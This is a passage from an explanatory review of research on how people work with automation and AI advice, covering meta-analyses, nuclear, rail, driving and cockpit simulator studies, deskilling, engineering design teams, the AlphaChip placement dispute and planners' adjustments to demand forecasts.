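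Feedback mattered most where the AI explained its answers. Synergy averaged −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) with explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 with both, though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference between the two groups was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn whether answers with that kind of explanation tend to be right.

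The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive figure comes from 24 effects in four studies. None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways that helped. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for the features in the 2024 analysis one at a time, the direction of the result did not change. In one of the four studies, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers even though they received feedback.

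Most studies also report only average performance over the whole session. If people rely on the AI badly for the first 10 cases and well for the last 20, the average hides some of the improvement. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded each case separately, and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about its performance.

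A plant rarely provides feedback as good as a laboratory's. If the software reports a worn bearing and the operator stops the pump, a technician may not open it for a week, and the operator may never learn what the technician found. If the operator overrules the software and the pump keeps running, the bearing may still be worn. Managers could send each repair finding to the operator who made the decision, along with the software's original diagnosis. This would cost little, but the operator would learn mostly about the pumps that someone opened.

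### Whether participants could know the best answer

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object to how researchers interpret many of these experiments. They argue that an experiment can reveal biased decisions only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided.

One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. The researchers tell participants that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are late, it predicts a delay for eight of them and for 18 of the punctual flights, so only 31% of its predicted delays are real. If 50 are late, 80% of its predicted delays are real. When both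 kinds of mistake are equally bad, a participant who sees a predicted delay should book if 10 flights in 100 are late and refuse if 50 are, but can't know which is true. A researcher who counts refusals as excessive trust in the AI is therefore judging participants by information they weren't given.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the decisions had a right answer, with some uncertainty about what it was. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to identify the best choice. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

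The objection does not invalidate the pooled scores. If people with the AI were right 69% of the time and the AI alone 73%, the combination was less accurate, whatever participants knew. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI can still show whether the AI changed their performance. But people who scored low did not necessarily reason badly, and might have done better with better information.

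They might also have ignored it. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people with the best score they could have achieved, and the fake-review task allows a rough calculation of that score. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but fixed its answers so that it was right on 22 of the 30 reviews. The 69% appears to come from a group who also saw notes that the AI was only 40% accurate on very short reviews and 20% accurate on those with many exclamation marks. When there are only two possible answers, the best response to advice that is usually wrong is to choose the opposite. Reversing the AI's answers on the ten reviews of these two kinds and following it on the other 20 would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%.

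The notes did not significantly improve accuracy on those ten reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know what to do once they learned the AI was probably wrong. Real operators may therefore need more information than a rational agent would, including how to act on what they learn.

### What the averages mean for a plant

Neither −0.23 nor −0.35 is a reliable forecast for a particular control room. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in synergy came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the −0.23 average. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive. A plant whose operators are better than its software has reason to expect an above-average result, but the spread is so wide that it would still need to test its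 own arrangement.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes operations difficult. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects came from laboratory or online settings in which people had one task at a time. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks as well. Only two of the 370 effects came from countdown designs, in which the system acts unless a person vetoes the action, so the averages provide almost no evidence about them. A separate meta-analysis on the degree of automation draws on simulator studies, which are closer to operating conditions.

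Average accuracy is also a poor guide where a few errors cause most of the losses. Suppose an operator reviewing 1,000 diagnoses corrects ten wrong ones and changes 20 right ones to wrong. Review lowers accuracy by one percentage point, so an experiment measuring accuracy would count this as evidence against synergy. If each ordinary error costs £2,000 but one of the ten corrections prevents a £1 million solvent release, review still saves £978,000 before the cost of the operator's time. A participant who judges 30 cases has only about a 3% chance of meeting a case that occurs once in 1,000, so a typical experiment would probably miss the rare case that determines whether review saves money.

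Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping a person for this reason even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person reduces the rare, serious errors. Designers can't assume that will happen, because people may accept the rare wrong diagnosis, as some of Manzey's students did.

In an MIT Sloan article, Michelle Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. The article recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. A plant could do this with old alarms whose causes it has since confirmed, randomly choosing which ones each operator diagnoses with the software's help. It should deliberately include the rare faults that would do the most damage and report the results for those separately from the average. Operators would have more time and fewer interruptions than on a real shift, so the test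 could miss errors they make only when busy.

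## Simulator studies of how much to automate

Simulators can reproduce the interruptions and time pressure of a real shift. Most simulator studies of automation compare two or more levels of it on the same task to find out whether people who get more help from a machine cope worse when they lose it.

### The predicted trade-off

Suppose a plant is choosing between two systems for its pumps. One diagnoses faults and leaves the response to the operator, while the other also chooses the response and carries it out. As long as both work, the second should deal with alarms faster and leave the operator more time for other tasks. If the software freezes during a fault, the first system's operator loses only the diagnosis, but the second system's operator must choose a response after weeks of not choosing any, and may not know which pumps are running.

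The "lumberjack effect", so named because taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works as intended, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who set out this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, attribute the worse performance to a loss of situation awareness.

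A plant can still save money overall if failures are rare. If the more automated system saves £50 on each ordinary alarm but costs an extra £20,000 whenever it fails during one, it saves money on average as long as it fails on fewer than about one alarm in 400. If operators coped equally well with failures up to some fairly high degree of automation, designers could automate that far without making failures harder to handle.

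### What 18 experiments found

Wickens and colleagues tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported enough detail to calculate effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the designs within each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. If an experiment compares three pump systems and each step up in automation brings a significant improvement, tau is 1. If the least automated system does significantly worse than the other two, which tie, tau is 0.82. If no system differs significantly from another, tau is 0. An improvement of one second therefore counts as much as an improvement of one minute, and a small experiment is likely to score 0 because it detects few differences.

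| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The first result is solid, but the other three are weaker than they look because the p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the p-value would be about 0.06 for return to manual control and 0.10 for situation awareness, so only the routine benefit would pass the usual 5% threshold. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, but the table also lists critical values for a looser 10% threshold.

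The workload result does not meet even that threshold, and its p-value appears to be wrong. The published test statistic, −1.284 from 12 experiments, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. Six of the 12 experiments found lower workload with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher workload. The meta-analysis still lists reduced workload among its main findings.

Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments and rose in two. These counts include both direct tests of what people knew and indirect signs, such as following wrong advice, so some of the apparent loss of awareness may be automation bias.

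### A possible boundary between analysis and choice

The effects may change more sharply at one step than they do on average. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action. In these six, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual control, so both the benefit and the harm were more consistent than in the full set.

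In the earlier pump example, this boundary lies between System A, which delivers a diagnosis, and System C, which also lists possible actions. The researchers suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the process, which helps them take over. They recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever returning to manual control is a serious concern.

The evidence for this boundary is weaker than it appears from the −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and both came from Manzey's research group, which also ran the life-support experiments on checking. The researchers also looked for the boundary only after they had seen the overall results. Designers can treat it as a reasonable hypothesis, but not as an established general rule.

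A separate flight experiment gives it some support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and in one version the pilot kept control of weapons release. In that version, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. Both kinds of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual control. Faster monitoring should help a pilot notice trouble, but the result does not show how well the pilot would perform after a breakdown.

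### A nuclear simulator study with no trade-off

Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could support design decisions in complex workplaces. They then analysed an experiment in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of the whole plant, and reported it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

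Eight licensed crews of three worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system. A computerised procedure system gave them four degrees of support, starting with manual work. In every scenario, a valve that should have closed stayed open. The experiment detected no decline in how crews with more automation handled the stuck valve, and they reported no clear difference in workload. Their measured situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction.

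Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other studies. In an earlier procedure experiment, automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or how participants handled failures. The slides also list reasons for caution, including that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, that they worked alone and that they did not have to use the procedure system.

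In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers flagged 17 of 144 observations as cases where operators had probably lost track of the process. After experts examined those 17, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. Because every crew had a high level of automation, the study could not show whether crews with less would have done better.

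In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from simulator records. They counted the actions of automatic controllers, subtracted the manual ones, and tried durations and other combinations. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios. Degree of automation is easy to rank when a researcher adds one function to an otherwise identical design, but much harder in a working plant, where dozens of automatic devices operate at once.

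### Why the dispute remains open

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. A plant valve failed, while the procedure system the researchers had varied kept working. Better support from a working system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To test how much losing that support would harm the crew's performance, the researchers would have had to switch the procedure system off or make it recommend a wrong step.

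They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. Eight crews may also have been too few to detect a difference between designs. With eight crews, a comparison of two designs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, but only about a 23% chance if it is half that standard deviation. All four scenarios involved a stuck valve, so crews may have expected the fault after meeting it once, which would hide any difference between designs.

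The awareness measure has its own weaknesses. After each scenario, operators judged which plant readings had been important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. A crew may also have worked out what happened by the end of the scenario, even if it was confused when the fault began. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by saying that it had detected differences between scenarios in other research.

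Operators' ratings fit the predicted trade-off better. As automation increased, operators reported worse cooperation with it and more trouble keeping track of the process. Wickens and colleagues argued that the original analysis gave these ratings too little weight. Ratings can't prove that performance fell, but licensed operators may notice problems that don't lead to errors in a short run.

Jamieson and Skraaning also cite other realistic studies that found no significant failure effect, but those were small too. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level of automation. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to detect conflicts better manually than with an unreliable aid, although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.14). The non-significant results in the two smaller studies were also in the direction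 of worse performance with more automation.

The nuclear experiment is therefore weak evidence that more procedure automation does little harm while the procedure system works, and almost no evidence about what happens when that system breaks down. The meta-analysis does include real breakdowns, but its weakness is that it includes few professional operators.

### What counts as an automation failure

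In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson addressed the objection about the valve. They argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it, and used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. Suppose a broken sensor on the pump reports no vibration. The diagnostic software processes that reading as its programmers intended and reports that the pump is healthy. Under the narrow definition, the automation has not failed, even though it gave the operator a wrong answer.

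*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* proposes a first classification of such events. Elementary failures are isolated faults in the automation itself, such as a loss of power or a programming error. Systemic failures arise from its connections with other equipment, as with the broken sensor. A third group covers breakdowns between person and machine, such as when the software changes mode without making this clear. Human and organisational mistakes, such as switching the automation off by accident, form a separate category.

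van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification. They argued that what matters to operators is whether a function still works, so any loss of support looks like a failure of the automation. Another response, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), shifts attention to what the display conveys, including when automation behaves as designed but still contributes to a dangerous event.

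These distinctions could change the result of an experiment, because an operator who sees a frozen screen knows to take over but gets no such warning when a broken sensor leads to a plausible diagnosis. But nobody has yet shown that operators respond differently to each category in the 2024 classification, so it is more useful for choosing test scenarios than for predicting behaviour.

Experiments cover only some kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies and matched 93 failure events to the classification. Of these, 82 involved breakdowns between driver and automation, and only two studies used systemic failures. Researchers also often stage several failures in one session. People miss a first failure more often than later ones, so a session's average can understate the danger to an operator whose software fails once in several years.

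### Rail signallers and a later nuclear test

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested expert users of a real automated system. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, controlled simulated trains in three ways:

- Under manual control, the signaller set every route.
- With fixed routes, the system sent each arriving train along a preset path unless the signaller cancelled it.
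- With timetable-based routing, software used the timetable to set routes and resolved conflicts between trains.

Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station and the signaller had to send trains round it. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored the whole run against the timetable.

| | Manual | Fixed routes | Timetable-based |
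|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Score for the whole run | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |

Workload was lowest throughout under timetable-based routing, but the closure raised it by 1.9 points, compared with about 1.1 under the other two arrangements. Signallers who had been doing little suddenly had to work out which trains needed a new route. They also had to limit what the software did, because its decisions are unreliable during disruption. They did this by placing electronic reminders on signals, which stop anyone from setting a route past them. Reminders are mainly a safety device, but signallers regularly use them to control the software.

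Scores did not differ significantly between fixed and timetable-based routes, and two signallers did better with fixed routes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from automating the repetitive work of setting routes. A railway could get that benefit at lower cost with the simpler fixed-route system.

These results support the routine half of the trade-off with real experts, though only six. They cannot test the other half because the simulator gave a single score for the whole run, so Balfe and colleagues could not separate performance before and after the closure. They did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated test for signallers. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for the more complicated effects of a closure to build up.

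In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues used a nuclear simulator to study a smaller change in automation. Participants followed emergency procedures with automation that either waited for their consent or acted unless they objected, which roughly matches the step from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale. Acting by default gave faster responses on only some tasks and didn't consistently reduce workload. On some simpler tasks, people felt more pressed for time.

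One possible reason is that a system that waits for approval lets the operator set the pace, while one that acts unless vetoed forces the operator to keep up. Heart and brain measurements also showed some effects that participants' ratings did not. An engineer who asks operators only whether a new system feels easier could therefore overlook some of its effects on them.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

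If people struggle to take over because they don't know what the automation has been doing, the display could show them. Designers call this transparency. For the pump, a transparent display might show that the control system has blocked a restart because the bearing is too hot, so the operator knows why the start button doesn't work.

A 2021 National Academies presentation offers transparency as an alternative to automating less. Lowering the degree of automation makes failures less harmful but also reduces the benefit during routine operation. A better display might avoid that loss.

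Evidence from professional crews is mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the activity of individual devices, such as controllers and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated screens showed what it was doing, but these screens did not improve crew performance.

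One device may be easier to make transparent than a whole procedure. An operator looking at a pump can see from a symbol beside it that an interlock is active. To follow an automated procedure, the operator has to understand which step the system has reached, why it chose that step and what it will do next, all of which keep changing. The third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and the display, so it cannot show which of them removed the benefit.

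The 2014 meta-analysis found no link between display design and the size of the trade-off, but it had too few experiments to rule one out. A plant that adds transparent displays should test them with its own operators, using the failures in which the operators would have to take over.

### Changing the division during operation

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of such systems and reported moderate benefits, measured by Hedges' g:

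| Outcome | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures are only a rough guide. The comparison group sometimes had fixed automation and sometimes none, so part of the benefit may come from having automation at all rather than from its adapting. The paper's estimates are approximate, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be surprising if they were calculated from different sets of studies. "Safety" mostly means awareness scores and responses to staged failures, because the experiments seldom recorded anything closer to an accident.

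Johnson found the largest gains when systems responded to the person's state, such as signs of high workload. Systems that responded to events did moderately well, and those that responded to falling performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. At the pump, a state-based system might take over minor shutdowns when the operator's heart rate suggests overload, an event-based one when ten alarms arrive together, and a performance-based one after the operator misses an alarm.

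Automation triggered by poor performance can feel like a reprimand. In experiments by Sauer and others that Johnson reviews, it sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Under high stress, people who could choose the level of automation themselves worked more actively and felt more confident than those whose system set it. This is a reason to let operators choose the level when they have time.

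Whatever triggers the change, Johnson recommends showing who is in control and why, and letting the person override it quickly.

### Watching without expecting to act

An operator can know who is in control and see the danger, but still expect the machine to deal with it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this with Volvo cars on a test track. In three experiments, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in the road, which the automation did not avoid.

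Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had the information they needed but did not realise in time that they had to act.

The test track may have made this more likely, since drivers could assume that the researchers would keep them safe. Half an hour is also too short to show how people behave after months with the same car. But the experiment shows that gaze and hand position are poor evidence that a driver is ready to take over. A plant that tracks whether operators are looking at the right screen would miss the same problem in an operator who sees the vibration rising and waits for an automatic shutdown.

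Situation awareness includes knowing what will happen next, so these drivers had lost part of it without looking away. A transparent display might help if it showed that the car was not going to stop. Showing the obstacle more clearly would probably have done little for drivers who were already looking at it.

### Whether operators lose skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators who mainly monitor would lose manual skill and knowledge of the process. Short experiments can't test this well, because skills take months or years to fade. None of the studies in Johnson's meta-analysis measured long-term retention. In two of them, people worked manually afterwards, and one of those two found a slight decline.

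In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 experienced airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised.

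The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position or were unsure which navigational step came next. They also had difficulty recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

This only partly fits Bainbridge's prediction. It also suggests that a few minutes of hand flying may not be enough practice if the navigation computer still decides where to go. For a pump operator, the equivalent exercise would be to diagnose a fault from the raw vibration trace as well as press the stop button.

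The study could not show that automation had caused the problems. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automated cockpits, and had no comparison group that had flown for years without them. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. It is also unclear whether wandering thoughts caused the problems or resulted from them, since a pilot who has more trouble following the navigation may find it harder to stay interested.

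In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

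The doctors were experienced, and the outcome matters more to patients than a simulator score. But the study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so something else may have changed. The four centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

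Even if AI caused the fall, three months of results aren't enough to tell whether doctors lost skill or changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for a highlighted box may search less actively when it is absent, but recover after a few days without the software. Lost skill would take longer to rebuild. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to withdraw the AI for several weeks, track how quickly detection recovered, and compare the results with those from similar centres that had never used it.

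## Evidence from engineering design teams and operations planners

Most simulator studies test operators who have seconds or minutes to respond. Engineers designing a bridge and planners ordering stock usually have hours or days, so haste can't explain most of the mistakes they make when using an algorithm's advice. Some companies have let researchers run experiments on real decisions and measure the effects on profit or working time.

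### Design teams whose problem changes

A design problem can change while a team is working on it, for example when a client alters the specification. McComb, Cagan and Kotovsky studied teams of engineering undergraduates who worked without AI and whose task changed twice in large, unexpected ways. Strong and weak teams worked very differently, so the same software might not suit both.

In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) tested a deep-learning assistant with teams whose members worked apart. The teams designed truss bridges, which are built from straight bars joined at their ends, and the researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through. The assistant helped the weaker teams before the change, but it hurt the stronger teams both before and after.

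Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, the research group's summary, adds that teams with AI did better than teams without it at first but later did the same or worse. It attributes the harm in strong teams to mental overload and misplaced confidence. A team that already has a good plan must stop to read and assess each suggestion, which takes time even if the team rejects it.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues would suggest the opposite, because combinations of people and AI did best where people were better than the AI. But it compared different tasks, and its participants mostly judged one complete case at a time. Designing a bridge involves a long series of connected choices, so one bad suggestion can affect many later ones.

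If researchers sort teams into strong and weak by their scores in the experiment, they compare the best teams that had AI with the best that did not. If the teams with AI did worse, then AI lowered the top scores, but this does not show that any particular strong team would have done better without it.

In a later experiment, reported in *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed better and adapted better to disruptions of the team. They also put more effort into handling information and explored a wider range of solutions. AI therefore doesn't always make design teams less adaptable, and its effect may depend on the type of disruption.

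The AI's quality also matters, and designers can misjudge it. *Are confident designers good teammates to artificial intelligence?* draws on a truss experiment in which 100 people worked with either a high-performing or a low-performing AI. According to Carnegie Mellon's summary of the group's work on decision-making, people often blamed themselves for the AI's poor performance, lost confidence in their own judgement and kept relying on bad guidance. This is the reverse of the algorithm aversion seen in forecasting experiments.

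### Experiments with generative models

Recent generative models can produce many designs quickly, so engineers have to choose among more of them. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) studied how 29 drone pilots and hobbyists and 127 engineering students chose from lists of AI-generated drone designs. The researchers varied the pictures and performance figures shown. Participants did not have to adapt a design to a new specification, so the experiment did not test how well teams cope with change.

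*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) randomly assigned people to teams with no AI (142 participants), one shared ChatGPT session (150) or a session for each member (143). AI improved team performance. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can help a team, but the task was not an engineering design whose requirements changed midway.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), logs and reflections from teams in a short research project suggested that AI produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Private AI sessions also made it harder for members to understand one another's work. Extra designs help a team only if it has time to assess them or the software screens them reliably.

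The sprint had no comparison group, and its authors present both problems as candidates for testing. None of these three studies repeats the 2021 experiment with a current model, so they don't show whether its warning about strong teams still holds.

### Chip floorplanning

In chip floorplanning, the division of work is clearer than in a team that chats with an assistant. Engineers set goals and constraints, and an algorithm searches for a layout that meets them. The main task is to place large blocks of circuitry, called macros, so that the chip is fast and compact and uses little power.

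Google's AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. It starts with a blank grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. Over many layouts, it learns which placements tend to earn a higher reward.

People still influence the result through the reward. Fully testing each layout would take too long, so the software uses a quick estimate called a proxy cost, which combines features such as wire length and congestion. Suppose layout A scores 100 for wire length and 40 for congestion, and layout B scores 110 and 25, with lower scores better. If engineers weight congestion half as much as wire length, A wins with 120 against B's 122.5. If they weight the two equally, B wins with 135 against A's 140. If the weights are wrong, the algorithm can return the worse chip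 even when it searches perfectly.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other influences on quality, including power delivery and the space left around each macro. It argues for learning the reward from experts' work instead of having engineers specify it completely. This would preserve some judgement that engineers find hard to quantify, but it could also preserve their habits.

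In *Nature* in 2021, Google claimed that its method produced chip layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than human ones on all key measures (The Register, 2023). Engineers had needed months. They already used layout software, so the claim compared two ways of dividing the work between people and software, not a machine with unaided people.

A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, challenged the claim in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). The paper compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a much older search method that makes small random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. On a test design with 532 macros, simulated annealing achieved shorter wiring and a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, in a fraction of the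 time and with less computing.

Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run its method as published. Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports two of Google's complaints, that the critics had not trained the system on other chips first and that they had used much less computing power. The revised assessment addresses the first complaint by also starting from the trained version that Google released in August 2024.

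Google also cites AlphaChip's use in real products, including 10 layouts in one generation of its AI processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus seven in a general-purpose processor. In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum that Google describes as upholding the work. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the addendum also disclosed that the study had used position data from commercial design software.

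Outsiders still lack a direct comparison between AlphaChip and other methods. Communications of the ACM quotes the computer scientist Patrick Madden, who asked why Google did not run the public benchmarks itself. The critics' tests can be checked but cover few designs. Google's list covers real chips but doesn't show how many AlphaChip layouts its engineers rejected or how another method would have performed on the same blocks. The evidence makes it plausible that Google's engineers find the tool useful, but not that it beats the best alternatives. If simulated annealing proved better, engineers could switch to it without changing how work is divided between people and algorithms.

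### How planners adjust forecasts

Google's list leaves out the layouts that engineers rejected, and most company records of decisions by people and algorithms have a similar gap. Demand forecasts are a partial exception. When a planner changes a computer's forecast, the company can store both numbers and later compare each with actual sales.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied planners' adjustments using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones.

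The researchers' earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail. Three manufacturers made monthly forecasts and adjusted between 61% and 92% of them. A retailer made weekly forecasts for two product groups and adjusted 14% in one and 8% in the other. Staff usually agreed on the changes in meetings, where they discussed promotions, weather and recent errors. The table gives forecast errors as a percentage of actual sales.

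| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Upward adjustments at the manufacturers lowered the median error but raised the average. Many were sensible, but some were so inaccurate that they outweighed the rest. At the retailer, upward adjustments roughly doubled both the median and the average error.

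About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, meaning that sales were lower than the computer's forecast. At the retailer, half did. Mistiming doesn't seem to explain the manufacturers' errors. If planners had been right about a promotion but wrong about the month, their next adjustment should usually have been right, but 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were wrong too, about the same as the overall rate.

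The size of an adjustment gives some indication of whether the planner had information that the computer's forecast lacked. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and colleagues reason that planners make large changes only when they trust their information. A small change may reflect a vague feeling that the computer's number looks wrong. But the bias towards high forecasts grew with the size of the adjustment, so planners with useful information still tended to overestimate its effect.

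Some adjustments may also have been responses to poor software. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast was more accurate on average than the computer's forecast. A company in that position should probably replace its forecasting method before spending more on reviewing the forecasts.

### Why records of overrides mislead

Most decisions don't allow this comparison. If a merchant keeps a product that the software would have withdrawn, the company sees how the product sold but not what would have happened without it. Even a sales forecast can affect sales, because a planner who raises the forecast may put more stock on the shelves.

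People also override recommendations more often in unusual cases than in ordinary ones, so a lower success rate for overrides doesn't show that they did harm. Suppose managers accept 900 recommendations, of which 855 (95%) turn out well, and override another 100, of which 70 turn out well. The company's records would be the same whether the software would have been right on 50 of those 100 difficult cases, meaning the managers added 20 good decisions, or on 80, meaning they lost ten.

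An analyst can compare overridden cases with similar accepted ones, but managers may have overridden the software because of something they never recorded, such as a phone call from a supplier. Two products can then look identical in the database even though the manager had a good reason to treat them differently.

Frequent disagreement with an algorithm does not by itself prove bias. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers often postponed orders when software recommended them and rushed to order when it did not. These departures suggest poor judgement, but a manager who knows a delivery will be late has good reason to order early.

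A randomised experiment can measure whether managers' overrides improve on the algorithm's decisions. Managers can enter their overrides as usual, and a computer then carries out a random half of them and follows the algorithm for the rest. Both halves contain equally unusual cases, so the average difference in results comes from the overrides. Managers shouldn't know in advance which overrides will take effect, or they may take less care over the others.

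Alternatively, a company can randomly choose where managers may override the algorithm. If this permission adds an average of £1 of profit per decision and managers override one decision in ten, each override adds about £10 on average, as long as the permission has no other effects.

When an operator and software disagree about pump bearings, a chemical plant could randomly choose some of the pumps for technicians to open at the next safe opportunity. The plant would then learn who was right, and the choice of bearings to inspect wouldn't depend on the earlier decision to keep a pump running or stop it. The plant can't make that earlier decision at random when a pump is full of hot solvent.

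### Merchants at car-parts retailers

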